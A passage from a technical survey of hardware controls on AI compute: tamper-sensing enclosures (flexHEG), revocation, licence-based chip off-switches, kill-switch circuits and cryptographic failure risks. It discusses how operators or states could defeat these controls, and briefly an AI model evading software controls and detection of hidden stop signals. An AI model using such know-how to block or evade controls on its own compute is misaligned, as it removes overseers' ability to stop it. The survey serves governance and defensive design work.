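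Location checks work well against a stranger running a server in a garage, but they don't help against a dishonest data-centre company, whose servers are where they should be. An outside body would have to inspect the servers, seal them and keep returning, because the company could install a device in minutes the day after an inspection.

### What revocation can repair

Nvidia can revoke the certificate of a GPU it no longer trusts. The next time a virtual machine checks that GPU's certificates, Nvidia's server reports the revocation, and the owner of the model weights can then withhold them. Intel and AMD processors have their own certificates, which the owner also has to check.

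Revocation works well against a known leak from a single device. Suppose an operator extracts the attestation key from one server and uses it to impersonate 500 others. Revoking that key's certificate makes all 500 fakes fail their next check, while servers with other keys keep working.

However, somebody has to discover the leak. The servers that Chuang and colleagues broke still had the best possible status. An operator that has extracted a key from its own machine has every reason to hide this, and no sensor will report the extraction.

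A flaw in a whole generation of chips is harder to deal with. If the flaw is in firmware, the vendor can issue a new version, and owners can refuse to send weights to machines running the old one. If it is in the hardware, as with TEE.fail, the vendor would have to revoke every processor of that type, including those of customers who have done nothing wrong. According to the Ethereum forum post, every TDX-capable processor since Intel's fourth-generation Xeon Scalable is affected. Cloud companies could not replace them all quickly, so the vendors would be under great pressure to leave the certificates valid.

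An update may not help even when the original fault was in firmware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how software alone can extract the root secret of an AMD EPYC Milan processor. The processor derives its attestation keys from this secret and the version of its firmware. Anyone with the secret can therefore calculate the key for a newer version and claim to have installed it. AMD cannot change a secret built into the silicon, so the only safe course is to stop trusting that processor.

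Revocation also takes effect only at the next request for a key. Nvidia's certificate check happens while the virtual machine is verifying the GPU, and a revoked GPU can keep computing with the weights it already holds. To clear its memory, an outsider would have to send a command through the operator's server. Gu and colleagues note that confidential computing does not guarantee availability, so whoever controls the server can block messages to the GPU, just as the operator of an IBM 4765 could withhold its kill command.

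If the operator has already copied the weights out, revocation comes too late, because the operator can run them on the same GPU with confidential computing switched off.

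## A sealed enclosure for AI accelerators: the flexHEG proposal

An Nvidia accelerator can prove which firmware it started with, but nothing in its published design reacts when the owner opens the server. The most direct remedy is to put the accelerator inside an enclosure like an HSM's. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes such a design, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work, and David "davidad" Dalrymple, one of the four co-authors, had the original idea. Petrie and Aarne's study of sealed accelerators is the technical volume of the same series.

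FlexHEG is designed for governments and companies that do not trust each other. A state might agree to limit the computing power used to train its AI models if it could check that its rivals were doing the same, but neither side would want the other's inspectors in its laboratories. A sealed device attached to every accelerator could measure the computing power used in training and report only whether the total had stayed below the limit.

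### The guarantee processor and its enclosure

The guarantee processor is a small computer between the accelerator and the rest of the data centre. It can read the data and instructions that pass in both directions, check them against a set of rules and block work that breaks the rules. The enclosure surrounds the accelerator, its memory and the guarantee processor, so that the owner cannot bypass the guarantee processor or feed it false readings.

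This protects model weights better than an ordinary HSM, which releases a key and leaves the readable weights in an unsealed machine. The guarantee processor can encrypt the weights before they leave the enclosure, so that only certain other flexHEG devices can decrypt them. A developer that trained a model entirely inside these devices would never need a readable copy outside. If the developer trained the model before installing the devices, it may still have old readable copies.

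Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to be simple and open source, so that outsiders can scan randomly chosen chips and compare them with the published design. Ideally, it would be powerful enough to recheck the work of one of the 192 processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, or about half a percent of the chip's capacity. To limit the influence of any one vendor, they suggest fitting three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and following the majority.

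Data that crosses the wall of the enclosure needs to be encrypted, and the computing power this takes depends on what is inside. For an H100, Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption would take about 0.5 percent of the chip's computing power for traffic to the wider network, about 3 percent for the faster links to neighbouring GPUs, and about 11 percent for traffic to the chip's own memory. These estimates favour a large enclosure that holds the memory and several GPUs.

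Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper sensors and the tamper response completely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger the response remotely. A command that could wreck every accelerator in a country would itself be a weapon, and an enemy would try to steal or forge it. IBM accepted a smaller version of this risk when it gave the 4765 a remote kill command.

As a result, a regulator could not use flexHEG's tamper response as a kill switch. To stop a model, the regulator would have to use the guarantee processor, which can prevent the accelerator from running. The enclosure is meant to stop the owner from removing the guarantee processor.

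### Ways to sense an intrusion

The established method is to wrap the device in a conductive mesh, as IBM does with its cards, and monitor the mesh at all times with a battery-powered circuit. Immler, Obermaier and colleagues (2019), in *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, note that makers of such HSMs typically ship them by priority delivery in insulated boxes with gel packs, because heat or cold could set off a false alarm.

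Radio sensing can monitor the whole inside of a server, whatever its shape. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) introduced an approach in which a transmitter inside the case sends out radio waves and a receiver records their reflections. Opening the case or inserting a tool changes the pattern. Petrie and Aarne caution that the prototype had been tested only with metal probes, so it is unclear how well it would detect plastic or glass tools. A follow-up, *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025), combines the radio with a panel that can change how it reflects the waves.

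The third option is a cover that works as a physically unclonable function (PUF). Manufacturing leaves tiny differences between covers, and a circuit under each cover measures its unique properties and calculates a key from them. The device does not store the key while it is off, so it needs no battery to preserve it. If someone drills through the cover, the measurements change and the device can no longer calculate the key.

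Immler and colleagues built such a cover, 14 cm square, from the kind of flexible circuit board used in ordinary electronics. They measured 115 covers to check that the differences were large enough to make good keys, then drilled into several of them. The cover detected drilling very reliably as long as nobody repaired the damage. The team estimated that one unrepaired hole 0.3 mm wide would destroy at least 80 bits of the key, which would leave an attacker about 10²⁴ possibilities to try.

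The cover protected the key much less well once damage had been repaired. After the team drilled and repaired a small hole, an attacker could feasibly have guessed the missing part of the key. A second check on the cover's electrical properties would still have detected the tampering, and the team had advantages that a real attacker would lack, such as knowing the cover's measurements in advance. Immler and colleagues concluded that ordinary circuit-board material is too easy to repair and that a stronger cover would need special materials. They were aiming for protection comparable to Level 3 of FIPS 140-2, one level below IBM's cards.

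They also tested three covers between −20 °C and +60 °C and found that the circuit could allow for the drift in the readings. An accelerator could easily heat a cover above 60 °C. They repeatedly heated some covers to between 90 °C and 110 °C, and most of their readings returned to normal afterwards. This shows that the material survives such temperatures, but not that the circuit can calculate the right key while the cover is that hot.

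PUF covers are also slow. Petrie and Aarne warn that calculating the key might take seconds, whereas active sensing can respond within milliseconds. The start-up measurement for Immler's cover took only 384 milliseconds, but an intruder could still do a lot in that time. The device therefore calculates the key once, at start-up, to detect tampering that happened while the power was off, and then monitors continuously for tampering while the power is on. An intruder might also cut the power during an attack, so the enclosure has to store enough energy to finish erasing.

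### What happens after an alarm

If the worry is theft, the device should erase its keys and any readable data. Petrie and Aarne add that somebody needs to find out about the alarm, or the owner might put a compromised accelerator back into service. They suggest that each accelerator send frequent "all OK" messages, and that investigators visit any accelerator that stops sending them.

Erasing keys is much less effective at holding an operator to a limit on its own computing. An operator that tampered to escape the limit would still have a working accelerator, with no guarantee processor to restrict it. Petrie and Aarne therefore want the response to tampering to disable the accelerator permanently.

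It could do so by deleting something the chip needs to start, damaging its circuits electrically or physically destroying it. Mehmet Sencan (2025), in *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, reported tests of physical destruction. Some electrical methods have to be built into the chip, while a manufacturer could add others to existing accelerators. For early systems, Petrie and colleagues would accept wiping only the memory and, optionally, the start-up code.

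### Getting the heat out

Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, about 50 times as much as IBM's 4767 card, and that heat has to pass through the same wall that keeps tools out.

*Can't Touch This* (Götte and Scheuermann, 2022) estimates how much heat can pass through a conventional HSM enclosure, assuming a layer of heat-conducting resin 5 mm thick and 5 cm square, with the chip at most 60 °C hotter than the air. About 30 watts would get through, compared with 600 watts for a good processor cooler without the layer. Moving 1,200 watts through the same resin would take a temperature difference of 2,400 °C, so manufacturers can't simply wrap an AI accelerator the way IBM wraps its HSM cards.

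Petrie and Aarne discuss two ways around this. The wall can run between the chip and its cooler, but then it must be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. Or the cooler can go inside the enclosure, and then air or liquid has to cross the wall. Air needs openings, which they would fill with metal foam. The foam blocks any straight path through the opening, and a radio sensor could monitor its exact shape. Liquid is easier to contain. The coolant could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop outside. Nvidia's NVL72 racks already need liquid cooling, so the industry's move towards denser racks makes sealing somewhat easier.

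Götte and Scheuermann instead spin the mesh around the computer at high speed, a design they call an inertial HSM. A moving mesh is much harder to attack, so it can be coarse and cheap. Because it only has to sweep past every point once per turn, it can have gaps through which ordinary fans can blow air. A sensor on the mesh measures the centrifugal force and raises an alarm if someone slows the rotation. At 1,000 turns a minute, a person trying to turn with the mesh would experience about 100 times the force of gravity.

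Their prototype spun at more than 1,000 turns a minute, although it vibrated and they had to clamp it to a workbench. Power and data reached the spinning part without interruption, and the sensor's readings closely matched the theory. These tests covered the mechanics and the electronics. The argument that an attacker could not get past the mesh rests on calculations, and Götte and Scheuermann accept that the shaft is a weak spot.

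The prototype has room for one or two Raspberry Pis, which are credit-card-sized computers. An AI server is far larger and heavier, although only the mesh has to spin. The motor also needs constant power, which Götte and Scheuermann put at up to 10 watts. A large laptop battery would keep it turning for about ten hours, so a power cut or delivery that lasted longer could erase the keys.

### Repairs inside a sealed box

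Large AI clusters break down often. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or nearly nine times a day. Meta attributed 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems, which is at most about 360 hardware faults.

The illustrative table below spreads these faults over enclosures of different sizes. It probably overstates the problem, because a restart fixes some hardware faults and others occur in equipment that could stay outside the enclosure.

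| GPUs per enclosure | Enclosures for 16,000 GPUs | Hardware faults per enclosure per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,000 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 2,000 | 1.2 |
| 72 | 222 | 11 |

With one GPU in each enclosure, the operator could discard the faulty ones, losing up to 15 percent of its GPUs a year. A sealed rack of 72 would develop a fault about once a month. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting spare GPUs inside so that the rack can keep running after a few failures. But if every fault disabled one GPU, eight spares would last only about nine months. Spares also work better in an NVL72, where every GPU connects to central switches and can stand in for another, than in Google's TPU grid, where one dead chip disrupts the routes between its neighbours.

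The alternative is to let technicians open the enclosure. Götte and Scheuermann designed theirs to be opened, with no hardened resin to remove. A device that needed repair would pass its secrets to a spare and delete its own copies. A technician with a signed authorisation could then stop the device during a set period, and its built-in identity would show afterwards whether the repair had gone as agreed. Götte and Scheuermann mention the internet's root key ceremonies as a model for involving independent witnesses.

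In this scheme, the operator signs the authorisation for a repair. That protects an honest operator from a dishonest technician, but an AI company under an outside restriction could authorise as many sham repairs as it liked. An outsider would have to approve and watch each repair. At the rate in the table, 2,000 enclosures with eight GPUs each could need up to six or seven supervised repairs a day.

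### False alarms

A tamper response that disables hardware must also have a very low rate of false alarms. Suppose a country has 100,000 enclosures, each with a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm in any year. The country would lose about 100 enclosures a year, or 800 accelerators if each enclosure held eight.

An operator could probably tolerate this. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, warn that even rare false alerts could interfere with training in a cluster of thousands of chips, but two a week would add little to the nearly nine interruptions a day that Meta already had. The main cost would be the lost hardware, less than one percent of the fleet over several years.

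The illustration assumes that false alarms happen independently, which is optimistic because accelerators in one building share cooling and power. IBM's 4770 erases its secrets above 90 °C. If a sealed accelerator had a similar limit, one failed pump could disable a row of racks. A saboteur who could reach the building's cooling system over a network could cause the same overheating deliberately, even if the enclosure's response could not be triggered remotely.

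Götte and Scheuermann argue that their sensor would rarely raise a false alarm, because it normally measures a force of about 100 g and even the 2011 earthquake off Japan shook the ground at only about 0.3 g. They say less about heat, which is the bigger danger for an accelerator.

False alarms also give a dishonest operator an excuse. If 100 enclosures fail every year for innocent reasons, the operator can ruin five more while learning to open them and report those as false alarms too. An inspector would have to examine every failed enclosure closely enough to tell tampering from a false alarm.

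### Companies, states and their own engineers

The mildest adversary O'Gara and colleagues consider spends little on attacks and is very keen to avoid detection. Covert and overt adversaries both spend heavily. Petrie and Aarne apply the distinction between covert and overt adversaries to specific uses of flexHEG.

A company subject to domestic rules would be a covert adversary. It would have to rely on a few trusted employees, because anyone else might report it. Petrie and Aarne point out that this is less of an obstacle than it sounds, since dozens of people helped make the technical changes that let Volkswagen's cars cheat on emissions tests.

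A state that is secretly breaking a treaty could assign hundreds of specialists to defeating the enclosures. If it decided to break the treaty openly, it could assign thousands, take its time dismantling the accelerators and apply a successful method on an industrial scale. Petrie and Aarne concede that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today. They knew of only four devices certified at Level 4, from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken these, but the makers publish little about how they work.

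Petrie and Aarne also say that nobody knows what it would cost to open each additional device, and this matters more than whether a state can open one. Suppose that opening an enclosure costs $50,000, which is in the range of Huang's rough estimate for extracting a key from a chip:

- Stealing a model requires one enclosure, so it costs $50,000.
- Freeing 100,000 accelerators from a limit on training costs $5 billion if each has its own enclosure.
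- If eight accelerators share an enclosure, freeing the same number costs $625 million.

An enclosure that a state can break may therefore still be useful for limiting large training runs, because the state would have to break thousands of them. It offers little protection for model weights, because breaking one enclosure is enough to expose them. Larger enclosures are cheaper to build and need less encryption, but a state would have fewer of them to break.

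The attacker may also have helped to design the enclosure. States that rely on flexHEG to verify a treaty would want a say in its design and manufacture, and each could introduce a subtle weakness that only it knew about. Petrie and Aarne think this may be very hard to rule out. Publishing the design helps because other states can study it, but they could still miss a flaw in how a material behaves.

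PUF covers depend on insiders in another way. A damaged cover disables an accelerator only if the accelerator needs something that is lost with the key. Petrie and Aarne suggest using the key to encrypt the accelerator's firmware or its tuned settings. But an attacker with one unencrypted copy of the firmware could use it to revive every accelerator they had opened, and one rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak that copy. The manufacturer would have to guard its firmware as carefully as a signing key, even though far more engineers need to work with the firmware.

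A state with its own chip factories could also leave an agreement without tampering with any device. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that it could do this gradually by making accelerators without flexHEG.

### What engineers have built so far

The published tests cover separate parts of the system. Immler and colleagues tested a cover without an accelerator under it, Götte and Scheuermann spun a mesh around a space for a very small computer, and Sencan tested a tamper response. Petrie and Aarne mention an early flexHEG prototype that monitors an accelerator through its power use. None of these tests shows whether a sealed accelerator can run at full power for months, survive repairs and still detect an expert intruder.

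Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (April 2026) still described full governance built into the chip as unavailable for most hardware. Nvidia already sells one part of such governance, attestation, but the feasibility survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concluded that even attestation on AI accelerators needed more research before regulators could use it.

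Building flexHEG into the accelerator would give the best security but take the longest. Petrie and Aarne estimate that such chips would displace older ones at the frontier of AI 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer starts work, or between 2030 and 2034 if it started now. They therefore recommend adding parts to existing servers, for example by replacing the network card with one that contains a guarantee processor.

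They outline an outside project costing $10 million to $100 million. Its first step is a tamper-evident enclosure for existing data centres, with no automatic response to tampering. They expect this step to take two to ten person-years and produce something usable within one to three years. An enclosure that could withstand a state acting openly would be a separate project, which they suggest governments, with their classified knowledge, might be better placed to assess.

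### Guards and inspections instead

The short forum comment *Anti Tempering in a data center you control provides very different tradeoffs* argues that if tamper evidence comes first, guards and inspectors may be able to provide most of the security. In its scenario, the GPUs sit in something like a military base, perhaps one that several parties monitor together. An attacker could still break in and defeat the enclosure, but would then need months to make good use of the GPUs, which would give the other parties time to respond. The enclosure would only have to slow the attacker down, so technicians could open it for repairs and its designers would not have to find every flaw in advance.

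The comment's central claim is that noticing a breach is much easier than preventing one. Petrie and Aarne partly agree. They would borrow seals and round-the-clock cameras from nuclear monitoring, and most data centres already have the cameras. Experts have reportedly defeated some of the older seals, but it would be difficult to do this unnoticed to a large share of a data centre's accelerators. Petrie and colleagues accept that simpler methods could make flexHEG unnecessary if the main states trusted each other enough.

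Random inspection works well against large-scale cheating. Suppose a site has 10,000 enclosures and the operator has secretly opened 100 of them. An inspector who examines 300 at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, if the signs of tampering are visible. If the operator has opened only one, the chance is 3 percent. An operator needs many accelerators to get around a limit on training but only one to steal a model, so inspection, like the enclosure, is weak against model theft.

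Inspectors could also watch the accelerators from outside. An accelerator's power use depends on what it is computing, and Petrie and Aarne note that this power use is hard to falsify without physical changes. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) explores this approach with measurements from an Nvidia H200. The 1,610 five-second recordings, 680 of them adversarial, cover 17 open models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. A meter on the power cable needs no seal around the chip and has no cooling problem, but it cannot show whether someone has copied the weights.

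*The Open-Weight Paradox* makes a different case for doing without special chips, arguing that existing hardware can already protect weights through confidential computing and related methods. That is reasonable for a company worried about hackers, but much less convincing when the threat is an operator with access to the machines, as the $1,000 attacks of 2025 showed.

The guarded-site plan depends on what happens after someone notices a breach. The forum comment explicitly assumes that the consequences will be serious and that the parties will have agreed on them beforehand. The months of delay also apply only to the hardware, since a thief can run stolen weights on other chips the same day. And a government that had openly abandoned a treaty could send the inspectors home and keep the accelerators running.

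## Chips that stop without a fresh licence

Several proposals would make each AI chip stop unless it regularly receives a new licence from an outside body. The chip would not have to detect an intrusion, and disconnecting it from the outside world would not keep it running. A government that expelled inspectors would still need new licences to keep using its chips.

### Codes kept away from the weapon

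AI-governance researchers use the permissive action link (PAL) as their precedent. A PAL is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code, which the people guarding the weapon can get only from a higher authority. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites the PAL to support a rule requiring several parties to approve a risky training run.

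The United States developed permissive action links (PALs) in the early 1960s, largely because it had stationed nuclear weapons with its NATO allies. At some airfields, armed aircraft stood ready with a foreign pilot in the cockpit, and the only sign of American control was one young sentry with a carbine. The US military resisted the locks for a long time but eventually accepted them because they let commanders disperse weapons in a crisis without losing control of them.

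The lock is useful only if the code is kept somewhere else. America's Minuteman missiles had a similar lock, and people still dispute whether its code was kept elsewhere. Blair (2015), a former launch officer and later a Princeton researcher, maintained that the code was eight zeros until 1977, and that the crews' checklists included making sure the panel showed it. The Air Force told Congress that such a code had "never been used to enable or launch" a Minuteman.

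The documents that Blair quotes mostly support his account. A 1973 technical manual listed 00000000 as the normal setting for the code switches, and the launch checklist had no step for entering anything else. The declassified 1977 history of Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, describes a programme to remove the code from the launch centres. The passage does not give the digits, but it shows that crews had the code with them until then. The command made the change so that one of the two crew members could sleep on duty. From then on, the code arrived with the launch order.

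The code's location mattered more than its digits, because eight random digits left on the panel would have restrained the crew no better than eight zeros. A regulator would make the same mistake if it gave a data centre five years of licences in advance to save paperwork.

Licensing chips is also harder than locking weapons. A weapon is almost always locked, so the code holders rarely have to act, but a busy accelerator needs permission all the time.

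### Thousands of locks on one chip

The think tanks CNAS and RAND both proposed licences for AI chips in January 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes RAND's version, in which a GPU without a valid licence falls to 1 percent of its normal performance. O'Gara and colleagues would use licences for chips exported to countries where thieves or smugglers might divert them, since a diverted chip would soon lose most of its value.

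Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues go further in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) and see licensing as a "controllable pause button" for AI development. They point to Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock features on Intel server processors. This shows that a chip maker can manage such locks commercially. But a customer who defeats one only avoids a fee, so Intel has not had to design for an attacker with a state's budget.

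The most detailed design comes from James Petrie, a co-author of the flexHEG studies. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, would scatter thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each accelerator. Each block does a simple but essential job, such as sending data left or right, and it stops doing that job when its permission runs out:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
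2. The block generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce, and sends it to an authoriser, probably through the chip's owner. The authoriser might be a national regulator or a group of countries.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
4. The block checks the signature and, if it is genuine, adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block halts the logic it controls.

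Petrie chose a design in which the chip stops unless it receives a fresh licence, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place. IBM's remote kill command for the 4765 had that weakness. Cutting the power also resets the allowance to zero, so an accelerator won't work after a thief unplugs it and takes it away.

The nonce prevents the owner from using a licence twice. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each, receiving two licences a day for five years, would use about 4 × 10¹³ nonces out of more than 10³⁸ possible values, so the chance that a new nonce matches an old one is about one in 10²⁵.

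The blocks take up little space on the chip. Engineers have built circuits for ECDSA, a widely used signature method based on elliptic curves, with fewer than 9,000 logic gates, and Petrie rounds this up to 40,000 transistors per block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100.

An attacker has to disable nearly every block without damaging the working circuits beside it, because a fault in any part of the chip spoils the computation. This reverses the usual situation in computer security, where the defender has to stop every attack and the attacker needs to succeed only once. Suppose an attacker can safely disable a block 99.9 percent of the time. The attack would almost certainly work on a chip with one block, but on a chip with 10,000 blocks, the chance of safely disabling them all would be about one in 22,000.

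That calculation assumes the attacker must defeat each block separately, which is reasonable for physical tampering. It does not apply to a weakness that all the blocks share, such as a design error, a stolen signing key or a broken signature method. An attacker could also look for a path through the chip that no block controls, so Petrie wants auditors to confirm that every path passes through several blocks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that the blocks lie exposed across the chip's surface, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them.

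### No secret on the chip

In the main design, the chip holds only a public key, which it can use to check licences but not to create them. The authoriser keeps the private key, so an intruder could examine every transistor without learning how to make a licence. The IBM 4758 needed its wrapping, battery and temperature sensors because it had a private key inside. Petrie's chip has no secret to erase, so it also avoids the false alarms that can ruin an undamaged device.

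Without a secret, however, the block cannot prove which chip it belongs to. The authoriser sees only a random number, which could come from a registered accelerator or a smuggled one. The authoriser can limit how many licences it signs, but needs inspections or some other check to know where they go.

One of Petrie's alternative blocks, designed to avoid relying on random number generators, makes each nonce from the block's identity number and a counter. This would also let the authoriser limit licences to chips on an approved list. The counter needs about 2,000 bits of write-once memory for daily licences over five years.

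### A firmware update and a stop signal

Petrie describes a design for the embedded off-switch but reports no prototype. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) proposed an earlier version that would work on existing chips. A firmware update would make a chip count its clock cycles and halt when its licence is used up. The example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second. It names one chip and carries a serial number, which the chip records so that nobody can reuse the licence.

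The chip must already reject unsigned and outdated firmware, and it needs some memory that its owner cannot rewrite. Nvidia's documentation suggests the H100 meets both requirements, but Petrie thought it might have only tens or hundreds of bits of this memory to spare. If 100 bits were free and each licence used one, weekly licences would run out in less than two years. Monthly licences would last about eight years, but a regulator that wanted to stop the chip might have to wait a month.

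Owners could also save up licences in case the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that the regulator issue more only after receiving signed evidence that the chip has used its old ones. Stockpiling is harder with the embedded blocks, because each licence is tied to a number that a block has just generated.

An attacker has to defeat only one protection in the firmware version. Petrie and Aarne note that physical interference during start-up can make some chips accept unsigned firmware. A flaw in any signed release would also remain exploitable on chips whose owners had not installed a later release. Petrie hoped that such attacks would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

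In April 2024, Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six. Two years later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still classed off-switches built into the hardware as plausible but lacking working prototypes. It judged licence checks that build on existing security features to be closer, because they need engineering but no fundamental research. Three of the eight proposals for international AI agreements compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) already include firmware licensing.

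*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), by a Princeton student, takes a different kind of switch further towards a working circuit. Its GPU runs normally until a trusted outside monitor sends a signal to disable or slow it. The signal is a 64-byte message, which the chip checks with a stored secret key and a counter that rejects repeats. The circuit inspects data on its way to memory, at a point hidden from both the operating system and the AI model.

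Forzani wrote the circuit in the code engineers use to specify chips and verified it for two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. The circuit recognised genuine signals, rejected repeated ones and switched the GPU as intended. It would take up less than a millionth of a GPU's area, and checking a signal took about 1,376 clock cycles, less than a microsecond on an H100. These results are for a circuit design, and neither GPU is comparable to a commercial AI accelerator.

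The thesis is mainly about an AI model that gets around software controls, so Forzani tried to hide the signal from outside detection by encoding it in ordinary-looking sentences. This was less successful, because statistical analysis can pick out the sentences and the GPU behaves noticeably differently while decoding them.

An operator could defeat this switch by keeping the signal from reaching the chip. The switch also has the HSM's problem of keeping a key secret. Anyone who extracted the key could forge signals and stop every chip that shared it.

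| | Firmware licence | Embedded off-switch | Forzani's switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops the chip | The licence runs out | The licence runs out | A signal arrives |
| If the operator blocks all messages | The chip stops when its licences run out | The chip stops when its allowance runs out | The chip keeps running |
| Secret needed on the chip | None | None in the main design | A key for checking signals |
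| Number of locks | One | Thousands | One |
| What the author produced | A design and a time estimate | A design with size estimates | A verified circuit design for two GPUs |

In *The AI Kill Switch*, a Princeton thesis, Malek (2026) looked at ways to slow a GPU without stopping it. In simulations, cutting the number of shared memory banks, which give the GPU's cores fast access to data, slowed it effectively. Malek then designed and tested a circuit that does this while the GPU is running. If an order to restrict a chip turned out to be a mistake, slowing the chip would do less harm than disabling it.

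### Whoever signs the licences

Licensing moves control of the chips from the operator, the insider against whom tamper sensors work least well, to whoever can sign licences. A signer can stop every chip under its key by issuing no new licences. If several parties must all sign, each of them can stop the chips, and Sastry and colleagues warn that this could concentrate "enormous power" in anyone with a veto. Any law requiring such switches would have to specify who signs.

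Someone who stole the signing key could run the chips without permission. The thief would not need to alter the chips' circuits, so an inspector looking for tampering would find none. The authoriser also could not cancel the stolen key on chips already in use, because the matching public key is part of the silicon.

Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, to limit the damage from one theft, and requiring a quorum of independent signers. The keys would be stored in certified HSMs. This is a better use of HSMs than putting them in the operator's own data centre, because the restricted company would have neither the device nor the right to appoint its custodians.

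Deleting this key would have the opposite effect from deleting a key that encrypts weights. If the authoriser lost every copy, all the chips under that key would stop permanently. Petrie therefore wants encrypted backups in several places, although each one is another copy to guard.

A licence authoriser, unlike ICANN, would need its key constantly. If a million chips had 10,000 blocks each, and every block needed two licences a day, the authoriser would have to issue more than 230,000 licences a second, unless one signature could cover many blocks. Computers would have to approve nearly all of them. An insider who could add chips to the approved list would then have much of a key holder's power without seeing the key, just as a bank employee could misuse the IBM 4758 through its permitted commands.

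The authoriser also has to choose how long a licence lasts. Petrie suggests a period of days, so that a network failure does not halt a data centre before staff can restore the connection or bring licences in on a storage device. An operator can also keep working for those few days after the authoriser refuses a new licence.

In the firmware version, the chip maker has more power than the regulator. The chip maker signs the firmware that contains the regulator's public key, so the maker could release a version with a different key or without the licence check. Petrie warns that someone could steal the maker's signing key or get an employee to add a back door. Chip makers should probably also not decide who gets a licence, because they might want to avoid the bad publicity of refusing one.

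### Whoever makes the chips

With embedded blocks, the chip maker cannot remove the lock by updating the firmware, but it could still leave the lock out during manufacture. A designer could leave one path uncontrolled, or a factory could produce some chips without working blocks. Petrie would have auditors check the final design, then take apart and photograph a random sample of finished chips. As with IBM's cards, the sample could miss a change made to only a few chips, and it would miss any batch that the factory never showed to the auditors.

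The random number generators also need attention because their integrity is, as Petrie accepts, hard to verify. If a generator produced only a few different values, old licences would start to work again. The auditors who approved eMudhra's root keys did not notice that the numbers were far from random.

Buyers have reason to distrust the blocks, because a fault could stop legitimate work and a malicious block could leak data. Petrie estimates that the nonces amount to roughly 10 KB of output. The operator of an isolated data centre would have to let these random numbers out of the building without being able to tell them from encrypted secrets.

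### When a signature method fails

The blocks in the main design all check the same kind of signature, so if someone found a way to forge it, 10,000 blocks would offer no more protection than one.

In July 2026, researchers disclosed that an AI model had found a serious weakness in HAWK, a signature scheme that experts had been reviewing for two years. HAWK was one of nine schemes that had reached the third round of a US government process in May to select more signature methods that quantum computers cannot break, according to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026).

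Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The attack cut the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme on 29 July.

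The practical damage was small because nobody had deployed HAWK, its larger keys are still impractical to attack, and the method does not work on the other candidates. But if a chip maker had already built HAWK into its accelerators, the withdrawal would not have changed those chips.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave a more general warning that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

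The statement names no algorithm and leaves open whether the weaknesses affect elliptic curves, as The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) points out. Petrie's 40,000-transistor block depends on elliptic curves. The two companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, but an accelerator with ECDSA wired into its circuits could not make that change.

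Petrie had already recommended building every chip with several kinds of block, each kind using a different method to check licences. Some of the methods should resist quantum computers, and ideally some should use no cryptography. If a quarter of the blocks used each of four methods, an attacker who could forge three kinds of licence would still be unable to use a quarter of the blocks.

One of the alternatives uses AES, a standard encryption method, with a secret key that the block shares with the authoriser. Another uses only a shared list of 10,000 random bits. Each valid licence must supply the 50 bits that the block requests. After 100 licences, someone who had recorded them all would know at most half the list and would still have to guess about 25 of the next 50 bits, which would take about a year at one guess a second.

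Both alternatives put secrets back on the chip. The authoriser has to store each secret too, so a dishonest employee there or at the factory could copy it. A chip with four kinds of block also needs four kinds of licence, so it would stop if the authoriser lost the keys for any one kind. These drawbacks still seem acceptable for a circuit that has to work for years and that nobody can repair.

### The weights are still on the disk

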